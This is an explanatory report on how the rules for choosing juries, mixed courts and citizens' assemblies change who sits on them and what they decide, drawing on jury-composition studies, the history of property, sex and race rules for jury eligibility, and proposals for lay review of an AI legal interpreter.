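# Controlling the Composition of Lay Review Panels Through Selection Rules

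## What a lay panel is and how its members are chosen

A lay panel is a group of people without legal office who decide or review a public matter. The most familiar example is the trial jury. Hans, Diamond and colleagues reported in *Judgment by Peers* (2024) that almost two-thirds of countries give lay people some part in deciding criminal cases. More recently, governments have turned to citizens' assemblies on issues such as abortion law and climate policy.

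A panel's selection rules are all the rules that affect who sits on it, from the definition of who is eligible to the last removal before it convenes. The rule-setter is the person or body with power to write, change or administer those rules, such as a legislature, a court clerk, a ministry or a contractor running a lottery. A rule-setter can influence a panel's decisions without speaking to its members. For example, if old and young people tend to judge the same evidence differently, a rule that reduces the share of young members will shift the results. This change in decisions caused by a change in membership is called the composition effect.

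### Juries, mixed courts and citizens' assemblies

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, distinguishes juries from other lay bodies by noting that a jury usually hears one case and decides it without a professional judge. In an American criminal trial, the jury decides guilt and the judge usually sets the sentence. The verdict sets no precedent for later cases.

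Countries in the civil law tradition, such as Germany and Croatia, more often seat lay judges beside professional ones in a mixed court. The two groups deliberate together on both guilt and sentence, and their votes typically carry equal weight. Japan's mixed court has six lay members and three professionals, but a majority counts only if it includes at least one professional. In the Argentine province of Córdoba, eight lay members sit with three professionals and can in principle outvote them. Studies reviewed by Hans and colleagues found that professional judges dominate the discussion and that lay judges rarely disagree with them. A Japanese lay judge serves for one trial, while a German one serves for a fixed term, so a single German appointment can affect many cases.

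Citizens' assemblies consider policy or constitutional questions, usually in an advisory role. Their members are chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. Lempert, in *A Way To Return The Constitution To The People*, compares them to juries with more members, more structured discussion and the ability to summon experts. Irish assemblies on marriage equality and abortion led to referendums and constitutional change (Fortune, 2023). On a smaller scale, Snohomish County in the US state of Washington brought together 29 randomly selected residents in spring 2026, for about 40 hours over three weekends, to recommend how the county administration should use AI (Mehr Demokratie, *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*).

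A few lottery-based bodies make final decisions. Michigan's redistricting commission, whose members come through three rounds of random draws, has final authority to adopt the state's electoral maps. In *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, Bagenstos (2026) describes it as the redistricting body in the United States that relies most strongly on sortition.

### From eligibility to seating

An American jury is selected in more stages than most panels, and different people or institutions control different stages. Legislatures define who is eligible. According to the National Center for State Courts' *A Primer on Fair Cross Section* (2010), most US jurisdictions require jurors to be adult citizens who live in the area and understand English, and they exclude people on certain legal grounds, such as a felony conviction.

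The court then needs a source list, the register from which it draws names. Often this is only the voter roll, so eligible citizens who never registered to vote never receive a summons. Legislatures can prescribe the lists, but much depends on the court administrators who update them and add others, such as driver's licence or tax records. Hans and colleagues note that courts have been slow to do this.

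The next step is the draw. At the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, software picks names at random from a "master jury wheel", the court's stock of names. The court then summons those people and tells them to fill in a questionnaire. It learns who is legally qualified only from their answers, so the eligibility rule, which comes first on paper, takes effect after the draw and relies on what people report about themselves. Further random draws produce the group that goes to a particular courtroom. The people whom a court has summoned, or who have volunteered for an assembly, are called the pool, or the venire among lawyers. The final panel comes from this pool.

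Many people who are summoned never appear. Some summonses go to old addresses, and some recipients ignore theirs, are exempt by law, or persuade the court to excuse them. The National Center for State Courts groups these reasons under availability, as distinct from qualification, and reports that in many jurisdictions availability and qualification together significantly change the demographic make-up of the pool. Legislatures write the exemptions, while judges and court staff rule on individual excuses. Judges and court staff also set an unwritten selection rule when they decide how hard to pursue people who do not reply.

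In the courtroom, the judge and the attorneys question the candidates, a stage called voir dire. Either side may then make a challenge for cause, which removes a candidate if the judge accepts the stated reason, such as a family tie to one of the parties. Each side's lawyers may also make a fixed number of peremptory challenges, which remove candidates without a stated reason, within some legal limits. The court seats the remaining candidates, up to the panel size set by law.

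The draw is the only random stage. The others are filters that somebody designed or operates, and even a fair draw from a skewed list will on average produce an equally skewed pool.

Mixed courts often choose lay judges by nomination instead of drawing them from a list. In Germany, communities are supposed to prepare lists of potential lay judges, but in practice the political parties propose the names. In Norway, a nomination committee typically picks registered party members. Courts also tend to reappoint lay judges who take the work seriously and have backgrounds similar to those of professional judges. Hans and colleagues link this to a surplus of older, male, well-educated civil servants on the bench.

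Assembly organisers invite people at random, but the membership also depends on who accepts. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025, the EPFL AI Center, part of the federal technical university in Lausanne, obtained 7,000 randomly selected addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, balanced by age group and sex. Organisers commonly fill the seats from the volunteers using quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of places for people with a given characteristic, and may use an algorithm to balance them. The process has no opposing lawyers with a reason to object, and one organiser may control the invitations, the quota categories and the final lottery.

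### How small losses multiply

A group that makes up 20% of the population would hold 20% of the seats on average if its members passed every stage at the same rate as everyone else. Suppose instead that they pass five stages at 90%, 90%, 85%, 90% and 85% of that rate. Both the numbers and their assignment to stages below are invented.

| Stage | Group's pass rate relative to everyone else | Group's share of those who remain |
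|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20.0% |
| Source list | 90% | 18.4% |
| Draw and summons | 90% | 16.8% |
| Excuses | 85% | 14.7% |
| Removal for cause | 90% | 13.4% |
| Peremptory removal | 85% | 11.6% |

Multiplying the rates (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.85) gives about 0.53, so the group keeps only about 53% of its expected strength relative to everyone else. The group is 20% of the population, so its weight in the final pool is 0.20 × 0.53, or about 0.105, against 0.80 for everyone else. Its expected share of the seats is therefore 0.105 divided by 0.905, or just under 12%.

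No stage in the table lowers the group's share by much more than two percentage points, so an inspector who looked at only one stage might well find the gap tolerable. Making the excuses stage alone neutral raises the final share only to 13.4%. Across all the stages, the group's expected number of seats on a jury of twelve drops from 2.4 to 1.4. If each seat is an independent draw, the chance that a jury contains none of its members rises from about 7% to about 23%.

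The calculation assumes that a loss at one stage leaves the later rates unchanged, which may not hold. If lawyers would have struck most of the excused people anyway, the two losses overlap and multiplying the rates overstates the total loss. Lawyers can also strike a larger share of a group's members when more of them turn up.

### Why lay people might review an AI legal interpreter

An AI legal interpreter would be an AI system with authority to decide what a legal or founding text means in particular cases. The founding text is the constitution or charter that the system is bound to apply. If a charter guaranteed freedom of assembly and a city banned gatherings after midnight, the AI would rule on whether the charter allowed the ban, and officials would have to obey the ruling.

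Informal reliance on AI has already reached the courts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) doubted that judges were yet delegating final constitutional decisions to AI to any meaningful extent, but suspected that the temptation would become irresistible in at least some routine matters. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reported a ruling that judicial immunity covered a judge who had allegedly relied wholly on AI in an order.

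Coan and Surden argue that people are mistaken to hope a machine would simply read a constitution's text because it has no party or career to protect. Interpreting a constitution takes value judgments, and removing them from one stage makes them reappear at another, which they call the law of conservation of judgment. Their shorter article, *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), gives a small example. The Third Amendment to the US Constitution forbids quartering soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent. Asked whether it also stops a state governor from moving in, ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered yes, because it took the amendment to protect homes from the government in general. Each system had chosen between the letter and the purpose of the text without saying so, a choice that judges argue over openly.

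Coan and Surden also put the central questions of two Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action in university admissions, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus under four sets of instructions. The two models always agreed with each other, but their answers changed with the instructions. With no method specified, both models upheld the abortion precedent. They overruled it when given a short instruction to apply the original public meaning, then upheld it when given a longer description of the same theory that put more stress on how often that meaning is uncertain. When presented with standard counterarguments, the models reversed themselves in all eight instances.

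The test was deliberately small and used 2024 models, which far stronger systems have since replaced. A current model may well stick to its answers better. The main argument still holds, because somebody has to choose the model, write its standing instructions, frame the question and decide how clear a meaning must be before it counts as settled. Officials could ask the AI to make those choices too, but they would be choosing to do so, and would presumably favour it more if they liked the results. Coan and Surden accept that some constitutional disputes are easy, with outcomes nearly everyone accepts. Lay review would add little to those disputes and belongs in the hard cases.

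In those cases the engineers and officials who configure the interpreter are making constitutional choices for everyone else, which is the best reason to let ordinary citizens check them. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains more broadly that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability. But the conservation argument also applies to a review panel, which moves part of the judgment to its members and, indirectly, to whoever decides how they are chosen.

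AI developers write "constitutions" that describe how their models should behave, and these are the closest thing today to a founding text for an AI to interpret. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, considers them the point where effort can most influence alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Because these documents are full of phrases open to interpretation, Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose that each developer set up an internal court. Users could flag a response that seemed to break the rules, an AI would sort the flags, and a bench of perhaps five to seven full-time staff would choose the cases worth hearing. The court would invite written arguments from the public and publish its reasons, and the developer would train its next model on the court's opinions.

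Darmon and Reed make company staff the default members because the work takes technical knowledge and only the developer can alter the model. But they leave the source of members open, and mention outside third parties, government officials and election by users. They cite as a warning the Oversight Board, the outside body that Meta created to hear appeals about content moderation. By their account it largely failed because Meta could reject its recommendations, its decisions applied only to near-identical posts, and it decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. A court whose opinions feed into training would have much wider effects, which makes it more useful if it is sound and more harmful if its membership is skewed. Unlike an American jury, which decides one case, a badly composed court of this kind could tilt a model's handling of every similar question.

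Other writers have designed citizen review for rulings by human judges. Lempert would let Congress or a number of states call an assembly of about a hundred randomly chosen people after a controversial constitutional ruling by the US Supreme Court. The assembly would meet for one or two weeks and hear from the justices. If the assembly disagreed with the ruling, lower courts would not have to follow it as precedent until the Court had revised it. Coccoma, Goodman and Zeitz (2024), in *Benching the Ref*, would give some 500 citizens the power to invalidate a landmark ruling outright. Roizin (2026), in *Force and Will*, prefers a standing body whose findings about contemporary beliefs would bind the Court on the questions put to it, though not on the outcome of the case. Lempert acknowledges that some questions remain unsettled, including who would organise the assemblies, which demographic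 categories would define a representative sample, and how far to trust lay people with the rights of unpopular minorities.

All of these are plans. As of December 2026, no citizen panel is known to have authority over an AI legal interpreter. The Snohomish residents only made recommendations. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity, but the assembly would consider how fast AI should be developed. The People's AI Constitution Council, proposed in Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would choose constitutions for models but would not review how the models apply them.

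A lay panel may also lack technical competence. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that assemblies are poorly suited to assessing technical incidents, and a panel that reviewed an AI's rulings would probably need specialists to explain how the system had reached them. Michigan's experience shows the risk of relying on experts. Its commissioners were mostly genuine outsiders, but they deferred almost entirely to their voting-rights experts, who wrongly told them to keep the Black voting-age population of districts between 35 and 45 percent. A federal court later struck down several Detroit-area districts as racial gerrymanders. Bagenstos, who helped draft the amendment that created the commission and considers its first cycle an overall success, notes that the amendment tightly constrained partisan insiders but put no comparable limits on the experts. A panel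 overseeing an AI legal interpreter would need to choose its advisers as carefully as its members.

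## How much the make-up of a panel changes its verdicts

Controlling who sits on a panel is useful only if different members would decide the same case differently. Economists have measured this composition effect best in criminal trials, where courts draw candidates at random and record the verdicts. Some of the effects they find are large, but the size depends on the country, the charge and the subject of the case.

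### Why comparing seated juries misleads

Bowers and colleagues compared the verdicts of juries that had many Black members with those of juries that had few, using 340 capital trials in the United States. They found that whiter juries were more likely to sentence Black defendants to death, especially when the victim was white.

But lawyers have already shaped those juries to fit the case. If prosecutors try hardest to remove Black candidates when their evidence is weak, all-white juries would hear more than their share of weak cases. They would acquit more often for that reason alone, so the comparison would hide a real effect of race. If lawyers behaved differently, the comparison could show an effect where none existed.

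Mock trials avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who hears which case. But the participants are often white college students who read a one-page summary and vote alone, with nobody's liberty at stake. Mock-trial results on race also conflict.

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, avoided this problem by studying the pool instead of the jury. In the two Florida counties they studied, Sarasota and Lake, software with no information about the defendants picks the people who go to each courtroom, so whether a pool includes a Black candidate on a given day is close to pure chance. Defendants who faced an all-white pool should be otherwise similar to those who did not, so a difference in their verdicts can be attributed to the pool. To check this, the economists tested whether the make-up of the pools was related to the charges or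 to the defendants' traits. Only 5 of 84 associations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

### What one Black candidate changed in Florida

The main analysis covered 712 felony trials from the 2000s. Pools averaged 27 people, and each jury had six members plus up to two alternates. Fewer than 4% of pool members were Black, so the analysis mostly compared pools with no Black members to pools with one or two.

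| | No Black person in the pool | At least one Black person in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants convicted | 81% (100 of 124) | 71% (148 of 209) |
| White defendants convicted | 66% (86 of 131) | 73% (180 of 248) |

Anwar and colleagues estimated that juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants, after adjusting for the pool's age and sex, the county and the year. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared. The estimated reduction in the gap has a standard error of 7.4 points and a 95% interval from about 2 to about 31 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is unclear.

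White defendants were convicted more often when the jury pool was mixed, while Black defendants were convicted less often. Black jurors therefore cannot simply have been more lenient or stricter than white jurors, because that would have moved both conviction rates in the same direction. Jurors of at least one race must have interpreted the evidence differently, or required a different amount of it, depending on the defendant's race. The data do not measure the strength of the evidence, so they cannot show which conviction rate was right.

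The effect also varied by charge. In drug cases, juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants at a rate almost 25 percentage points higher than white defendants, and the gap reversed when the pool was mixed. The pattern was similar for violent crimes. For property crimes, the effect was not significant, and the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. Each group of trials is small, so the contrast between charges is suggestive at best.

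### How a candidate who never sits can matter

Although 64% of the jury pools had at least one Black member, a Black juror or alternate sat in only 28% of the trials. This makes the pool's large effect surprising.

The make-up of a jury probably affects its verdicts partly because a Black juror has a vote and may change how the others behave. In mock trials of a Black defendant run by the psychologist Samuel Sommers, mixed juries deliberated longer and discussed more of the facts than all-white ones. White members of the mixed juries were also less likely to vote to convict than white members of all-white juries, even before deliberation began.

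The other part of the effect arises because lawyers have a limited number of peremptory challenges. Suppose a prosecutor has six and ranks the candidates by how likely they are to acquit. From an all-white pool, she removes the top six. If the pool also includes a Black candidate whom she ranks first, she removes that person and only five of the white candidates. The sixth white candidate ends up on the jury, which therefore leans further towards acquittal than it would have, even though the Black candidate does not serve.

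Anwar and colleagues estimated an effect about 2.5 times as large with the pool-based method as with a simple comparison of seated juries. Either lawyers' choices had hidden the effect of the seated jurors, or candidates who never sat were influencing verdicts in the way just described. They favour the second explanation but say they cannot settle the question. Under either explanation, judging a selection rule only by who finally sat would badly underestimate its effect.

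### A standing skew between neighbourhoods

The Florida result concerns day-to-day chance. A rule-setter would be more interested in a skew that favours the same people year after year, like the one in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2021), in *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences*, used records of about 300,000 people who answered a jury summons there between 2005 and 2012. They divided each zip code's (postal district's) share of the jury pools by its share of the adult population, so a ratio of 1 means equal representation.

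A quarter of the zip codes scored below 0.61 and another quarter above 1.39. The over-represented zip codes were mostly in the suburbs. Their residents were on average 65% white and 10% Black, compared with 26% white and 26% Black in the under-represented ones, and their median family income was twice as high. Nearly all of this skew was already present in the jury pools before lawyers began questioning potential jurors. The under-represented neighbourhoods also tended to supply a disproportionate share of defendants.

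The economists again used chance variation to test whether the skew affected outcomes. The court assigned about 65 people at random to each trial, so some defendants' pools were more suburban than others. Texas lets defendants choose to have the jury set the sentence. The main analysis covered 734 trials in which the jury decided both guilt and punishment and could impose a life sentence. The economists counted an acquittal as zero years and a life sentence as 99.

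For Black defendants, each extra ten percentage points of the pool that came from the most over-represented zip codes instead of the middle of the range added about nine years to the average sentence and raised the chance of a life sentence by about nine percentage points. There was no significant effect for White or Hispanic defendants, although there were far fewer of them.

Anwar and colleagues then calculated the effect of drawing pool members from each neighbourhood in proportion to its adult population. The most over-represented zip codes held 12% of the adult population and the most under-represented held 46%, yet each group provided 25% of pool members. Proportional representation would cut Black defendants' median sentence by about 50%, from 31.5 years to 16, and their chance of a life sentence by 67%.

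The 50% figure is imprecise. The standard error on the 16 years is 8.2, so a rough 95% interval runs from just below zero to 32 years (p = 0.055). The evidence for a fall in the average sentence, from 37 years to about 22, is somewhat stronger (p = 0.029). The economists treat their simulations as an upper bound because they used population counts from 2000, which make suburbs that grew quickly afterwards look more over-represented than they really were. The calculation also assumes that the additional jurors from neglected neighbourhoods would behave like the ones who already turn up.

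It is also unclear what about the neighbourhoods mattered, because the court did not record jurors' race. More jurors from central Houston might mean more Black jurors, or more jurors of any race who have lived in mixed areas and see the charges differently. There is good evidence that the skew lengthened Black defendants' sentences, but much weaker evidence that it doubled them.

### Political parties and the subject of the case

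Most rule-setters who wanted to steer a panel would care about its politics, and Sweden allows a direct test of how politics affects verdicts. In serious Swedish criminal cases, one professional judge sits with three lay judges, all with equal votes. Political parties nominate the lay judges for four-year terms, in proportion to each party's local strength. At the Gothenburg District Court, coordinators schedule the lay judges long before anyone knows which cases will come up, then assign them to courtrooms in list order.

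*Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) studied 956 of the court's cases from 2009 to 2012, mostly violent offences, excluding defendants who fully admitted guilt. Surveys showed that supporters of the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party, wanted harsher punishment than other voters, while supporters of the Left Party wanted milder punishment. One might therefore expect Sweden Democrat lay judges to convict more often and Left Party ones less often.

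A panel member's party affected verdicts when the case touched something the party cared about. A Sweden Democrat on the panel made no difference to convictions overall, but raised the share of charges that ended in conviction by 17 percentage points when the defendant had an Arabic-sounding name. A Left Party member raised that share by 14 points when the victim was a woman, which fits the party's feminist programme but not its general leniency on crime.

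The 17-point estimate rests on few people. Sweden Democrats sat on 9% of the panels and 22% of the defendants had Arabic-sounding names, so probably only about two dozen defendants with such names faced a panel that included a Sweden Democrat. However, *Political Bias in Court?* (Martén, 2015) supports the general finding. It found that lay judges' parties also affected whether asylum appeals succeeded in Sweden's migration courts, where lay judges are again assigned effectively at random.

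Published votes would have revealed little of this, because fewer than 2% of the lay judges in Gothenburg dissented from the verdict. But the same people served with different colleagues in different cases, so Anwar and colleagues could see that members of the Left Party and the Sweden Democrats both moved more centrist colleagues towards their own position. Some colleagues changed their vote only to make the decision unanimous, which didn't affect the result. At least a third of the Left Party members' influence on their colleagues did change results, whereas the Sweden Democrats affected results almost entirely through their own votes.

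### Why English juries look even-handed

Research in England and Wales suggests otherwise. Cheryl Thomas, a professor at University College London, has run simulated jury trials and analysed court records. According to the University of Birmingham's *Ground-Breaking Research Debunks Jury Myths*, her first large project, published in 2007, found that the verdicts of racially mixed juries did not discriminate by the defendant's ethnicity. Some individual jurors, however, were more lenient towards defendants from backgrounds similar to their own.

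Thomas then repeated the simulation with all-white juries in Nottingham and Winchester. According to a lecture handout from Gresham College (2022), these juries were no more likely to convict a Black or Asian defendant than a white one. But when the victim belonged to an ethnic minority, jurors in Nottingham, the more diverse of the two places, found it harder to reach a verdict and were more likely to convict a white defendant. Gresham College also notes that jurors who know researchers are watching may suppress a bias they would show in a real trial.

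The court records don't have that weakness, and they form a far larger dataset. Thomas's *Ethnicity and the Fairness of Jury Trials in England and Wales 2006-2014* (2017) used almost 400,000 jury verdicts. The project has since covered 18 years of verdicts from all Crown Courts, which hold jury trials. Counsel's *How the jury system really works* reports that minority defendants are still no more likely than white defendants to be convicted.

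But a count of verdicts by defendants' ethnicity does not test whether a jury's make-up affects its verdicts. In Florida, the same count would have shown juries convicting 74.5% of Black defendants and 70.2% of white ones, a gap of only about four points, although the gap was 15 points among defendants who faced all-white pools. Similar overall conviction rates can result from juries that all behave alike or from juries that err in opposite directions. Counsel's *The safeguard we are about to discard*, an article in favour of juries, accepts that people have sometimes overstated Thomas's research as proof that jury trial is free of racial bias.

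The simulations are therefore the better evidence against a large effect in England, since they kept the case the same and changed the defendant. David Lammy, the politician who led a government-commissioned review of how the justice system treats minorities, argued in a speech, *Justice for All?*, that prejudice gets outvoted because twelve jurors have to justify their opinions to one another. This may well help, but it cannot fully explain the English findings, because Florida's jurors also had to discuss the case and reach a unanimous verdict.

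Other differences between the English and Florida juries may matter as much. English juries have twelve members, while Florida's had six. English lawyers also have no peremptory challenges, so they cannot use one up on a candidate who never sits. According to Slaw's *Are Juries Fair?*, Thomas warned against relying on foreign research to understand English juries. The same warning applies to using the English results to reassure an American court.

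### Close cases, contested values and legal meaning

Two 2026 publications on professional decision-makers also reach different conclusions. Bowman, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Race and Ethnicity in the Courtroom Workgroup*, found that racially diverse groups of courtroom professionals in Florida felony cases were generally less punitive, with different patterns for Black and Hispanic defendants. The mix of cases may explain some of these associations. A Swedish study of about 55,000 first-time asylum applications and 814 case officers found that the officials' sex, experience, education and country of birth made no difference to the outcome, according to Uppsala University's *Does it matter which Migration Agency official handles or decides an asylum case?* (2026).

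In Sweden, officials' backgrounds did not affect first decisions on asylum, but lay judges' parties did affect decisions on appeal. These results are compatible, because party is a much better guide than background to what someone thinks about immigration. Career officials also share training and guidance, which probably limits the influence of their personal views, and many applications may have an obvious answer.

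The make-up of a panel affects its verdict much more in a close case than in a clear one. Anwar and colleagues describe a juror whose chance of voting to convict is eˣ/(1 + eˣ), where x measures how strongly the juror leans towards conviction. At x = 0 the chance is 50%, and replacing that juror with one whose x is 0.7 higher raises it to 67%. When the evidence is so strong that the first juror is already 98% likely to convict, the same replacement raises the chance only to 99%.

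Trials are mostly close cases, at least in the United States. Prosecutors tend to drop weak cases, and almost 90% of defendants in the federal courts plead guilty. The Florida and Texas estimates therefore apply to the cases that went to trial, and panel composition would matter less across all criminal charges.

A panel that reviewed an AI legal interpreter would also see mostly hard cases, and those cases would depend on values more than most trials do. A jury usually has to decide what happened, and people with different politics can agree on that if the evidence is good. The panel might have to decide whether a charter's guarantee of free assembly protects a gathering after midnight, which more evidence would not settle. For both reasons, the panel's composition should matter at least as much as a jury's.

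The closest evidence supports this, although most of it concerns professional judges. Anwar and colleagues review research that generally finds that American judges' politics affect their decisions on issues such as abortion and environmental regulation, where the dispute is often about what the law means. *Inferring individual preferences from group decisions*, a study of the Swiss court that hears asylum appeals, found that judges' preferences varied strongly with their party. Sitting in panels of three moderated the differences, but in 45% of cases the presiding judge's view alone appeared to decide the outcome. Asylum appeals involve questions of both fact and law, so they are a better guide here than a robbery trial.

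The specific numbers do not carry over to citizen panels. The Florida effect came from a match between the race of the jurors and the race of the defendant, and an abstract question about a text may involve no defendant. A citizen panel might also deliberate for weeks and have a hundred members, which would dilute each member's influence. But a larger panel would still be skewed if it were drawn from a skewed pool like the one in Harris County.

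No published study appears to have randomly varied a lay panel's membership and measured how its reading of a constitution changed. For now, the Gothenburg results are probably the best guide to which characteristics would matter. There, a lay judge's party affected verdicts only in certain kinds of case, so a panel that is well balanced for disputes about policing could still be badly skewed for disputes about religion.

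## Setting who is eligible to serve

A designer first decides who is eligible to serve, and no later stage can bring back the people this decision excludes. Legislatures have restricted eligibility by property, sex, race, belief, criminal record and place of residence, usually on the stated ground that some people lacked the ability or independence to judge. In several cases, the people excluded would also have judged differently from those who were eligible.

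### Property

From at least 1414, an English juror had to own freehold land worth 40 shillings a year. According to Friends of Devon's Archives, an Act of 1664 raised the threshold to £20 to secure "more able and sufficient Jurors". Parliament also wanted to stop sheriffs from taking payments to excuse the ablest men from service. The theory was that wealthier men would be better educated and harder to bribe.

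The Juries Act 1825 set the rules that governed most English juries until the 1970s. A man aged 21 to 60 qualified if he owned land worth £10 a year, held a long lease worth £20 a year, occupied premises rated for local tax at £20 (£30 in London and Middlesex), or occupied a house with at least fifteen windows.

Some officials then added their own criteria. *Jury selection in Victorian England* (Hanly, 2021) describes an undersheriff of Lancashire who told a parliamentary committee that he and his colleagues used only about half of the qualified men. He thought poorly of the rest, particularly publicans and beer sellers.

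Crosby (2018) found in *Keeping women off the jury in 1920s England and Wales* that the property test still confined juries to the top few per cent of the local population in the 1920s. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, described the typical jury in 1956 as "male, middle-aged, middle-minded and middle-class". In January 1971, a minister told the House of Commons that finding out what proportion of qualified jurors were women would take too much time and money (Hansard, 1971). Parliament replaced the property test with registration as a voter through Acts of 1972 and 1974.

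No study appears to have measured how the wealth test changed English verdicts. The Harris County results suggest that the test could have affected them, but the neighbourhoods there differed in race as well as wealth.

### Admitting women to the Old Bailey

English law also barred women from trial juries until the Sex Disqualification (Removal) Act 1919. Supporters of the bar argued that most women worked at home and lacked the worldly experience to judge, and that they were too delicate for what they would hear in court. After the Act passed, officials had to write the rules and update the juror lists, so London juries had no women until January 1921.

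In *A Jury of Her Peers*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2017) measured how making women eligible for juries affected verdicts. They transcribed more than 3,000 handwritten case records from 1918 to 1926 from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. About 2,150 were jury trials, and in the rest the defendant confessed. They inferred each juror's sex from the first name and compared convictions in the three years before women joined juries with convictions in the three years after. By 1923 about 90% of juries included a woman, and the average jury of twelve had almost two and a half women.

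| Type of case | Change in conviction rate, adjusting for court and offence | Change after adjusting for other case details too |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | +0.1 points | −1.9 points |
| Sex offences | +17.5 points (significant) | +16.1 points (significant) |
| Violent offences | −6.6 points | −9.7 points (significant) |
| Property offences | −4.7 points | −12.6 points (significant) |
| Other offences | −4.4 points | −4.7 points |

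The overall conviction rate hardly changed, but the rate for sex offences rose by about 16 or 17 percentage points, a large change given that it averaged 46% over the whole period. These estimates are based on 289 cases, and a rough 95% interval for the lower one runs from 3 to 29 points.

Convictions for violence fell overall, but the change also depended on the victim's sex. Before the reform, juries convicted at about the same rate whether the victim was a man or a woman. Afterwards, the rate was 20 percentage points higher when the victim was a woman. Left Party lay judges in Gothenburg had a similar effect.

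Some of the rise for sex offences may have come from changes in which men served and how they decided, because women often did not sit in those trials. After the reform, at least one woman sat on only 56% of juries in rape cases and 27% in cases of other sex offences. A judge who asked for an all-male jury might have signalled that the case was serious, and lawyers who used their challenges on women had fewer left for men.

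However, the timing suggests that the women themselves mattered. In 1921, when women sat on fewer than a fifth of sex-offence juries, the estimated rise was only 6 points and not significant. It reached 19 points in 1922 and 33 in 1923, by which time women sat in these cases about as often as in others.

Public attitudes to sex offences could have shifted in the same years, and the study had no comparison court without women jurors. The economists checked whether different cases were reaching trial and found that, within each type of offence, defendants pleaded guilty as often as before and sentences after guilty pleas did not change. They also examined juries that stayed on from an earlier trial, since lawyers had less opportunity to fit those juries to the case. More women on such a jury again meant more convictions for violence against women than for violence against men. The direction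 of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

### How women stayed off juries after 1919

Outside London, the 1919 Act often changed much less. *How women finally got the right to jury service* (Crosby, 2018) reports that 6,758 men and 1,503 women qualified as jurors in Bristol in 1925. The property test caused most of the gap, because the home usually belonged to the husband or was in his name. According to *Juries*, a National Council of Women leaflet from the period, married women aged 30 or over could be called to some borough courts but not to county juries.

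Ten towns had long chosen jurors by local custom and could ignore the property test, a freedom they used in opposite ways. In autumn 1920, every jury for serious crimes in Leicester, Lincoln and Nottingham had six men and six women, while such juries in Norwich, Bristol and Exeter had no women.

Judges wanted one national rule, arguing that local custom might leave some towns without any women jurors. The Home Office, the ministry in charge, warned that extending the property test would disqualify far more women than men. The judges won in December 1920. Crosby's *The Jury Franchise and Ideals of Citizenship in Interwar Britain* stresses how little Parliament debated the bill, which the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, presented as an administrative emergency. The undersheriff of Newcastle complained afterwards that the proportion of women would be "considerably less".

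A second change, two years later, was meant to save on printing. Instead of producing separate jury lists, officials marked a "J" beside the names of qualified people on the electoral register. Jurors now had to be registered voters as well as property holders. A woman who owned property in one place but lived with a male relative in another no longer qualified. The change also excluded foreigners, who had been eligible after ten years' residence, and conscientious objectors, whom Parliament had temporarily barred from voting for refusing to fight in the First World War.

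Judges and officials further reduced the number of women on juries. Judges could order an all-male jury or invite women to leave an unpleasant trial, and lawyers could use peremptory challenges against them. In the regions Crosby studied, all-male juries tried at least 91% of sexual-offence cases without a female victim. First 100 Years' *Keeping Women Off The Jury* (2017) compares the people who qualified with those who sat. Leicester had 1.8 women among every twelve qualified people but 3.1 on its average jury. In Norwich, the figures were 2.0 and 1.6. The formal rule was therefore a poor guide to who would serve.

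Crosby's *Identifying Women Jurors and Institutionalising Women's Citizenship* (Legal History Miscellany, 2026) returns to Bristol's summoning records. Between 1920 and 1939, a man who had been summoned once had a 44% chance of being summoned again, compared with 20% for a woman. Local officials meanwhile argued that women should no longer be summoned because they had less experience than the men, though the officials had caused this inexperience themselves. They also complained that women asked to be excused far more often than men. Crosby compared the women summoned with those who turned up and found that this was untrue.

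### Making women volunteer

Some American states let women serve on juries only if they volunteered. In Florida, a woman had to tell the court clerk that she was willing to serve, while men were liable automatically. The stated reason was that jury duty should not take women away from their families.

An all-male Florida jury convicted Gwendolyn Hoyt of murdering her husband. She challenged the state's rule that women could serve on juries only if they volunteered. In her county, about 220 of some 46,000 registered women voters had done so, and the jury list of about 10,000 people included ten women. In *Hoyt v. Florida* (1961), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule, reasoning that a woman was "still regarded as the center of home and family life".

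The Court rejected a similar rule from Louisiana in *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975). Women made up 53% of the eligible people in the district but no more than 10% of those on the jury wheel, and the pool of 175 for Billy Taylor's jury included none. Taylor was a man, but the Court held that any defendant is entitled to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community. States could still excuse people for whom service would be a real hardship, but could no longer presume that it would be one for nearly every woman.

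Florida's rule let any woman serve, but the resulting list was 99.9% male. To understand an eligibility rule's effect, a designer should therefore ask what happens to people who take no action.

### Race

A West Virginia law of 1873 limited jury service to "white male persons" aged 21 or over. A jury chosen under this law convicted Taylor Strauder, a Black man, of murder. In *Strauder v. West Virginia* (1880), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law denied him equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment. Justice William Strong called the exclusion "practically a brand" upon Black citizens. He also recognised that a jury's composition can affect its verdict, noting that prejudice against particular classes often sways jurors.

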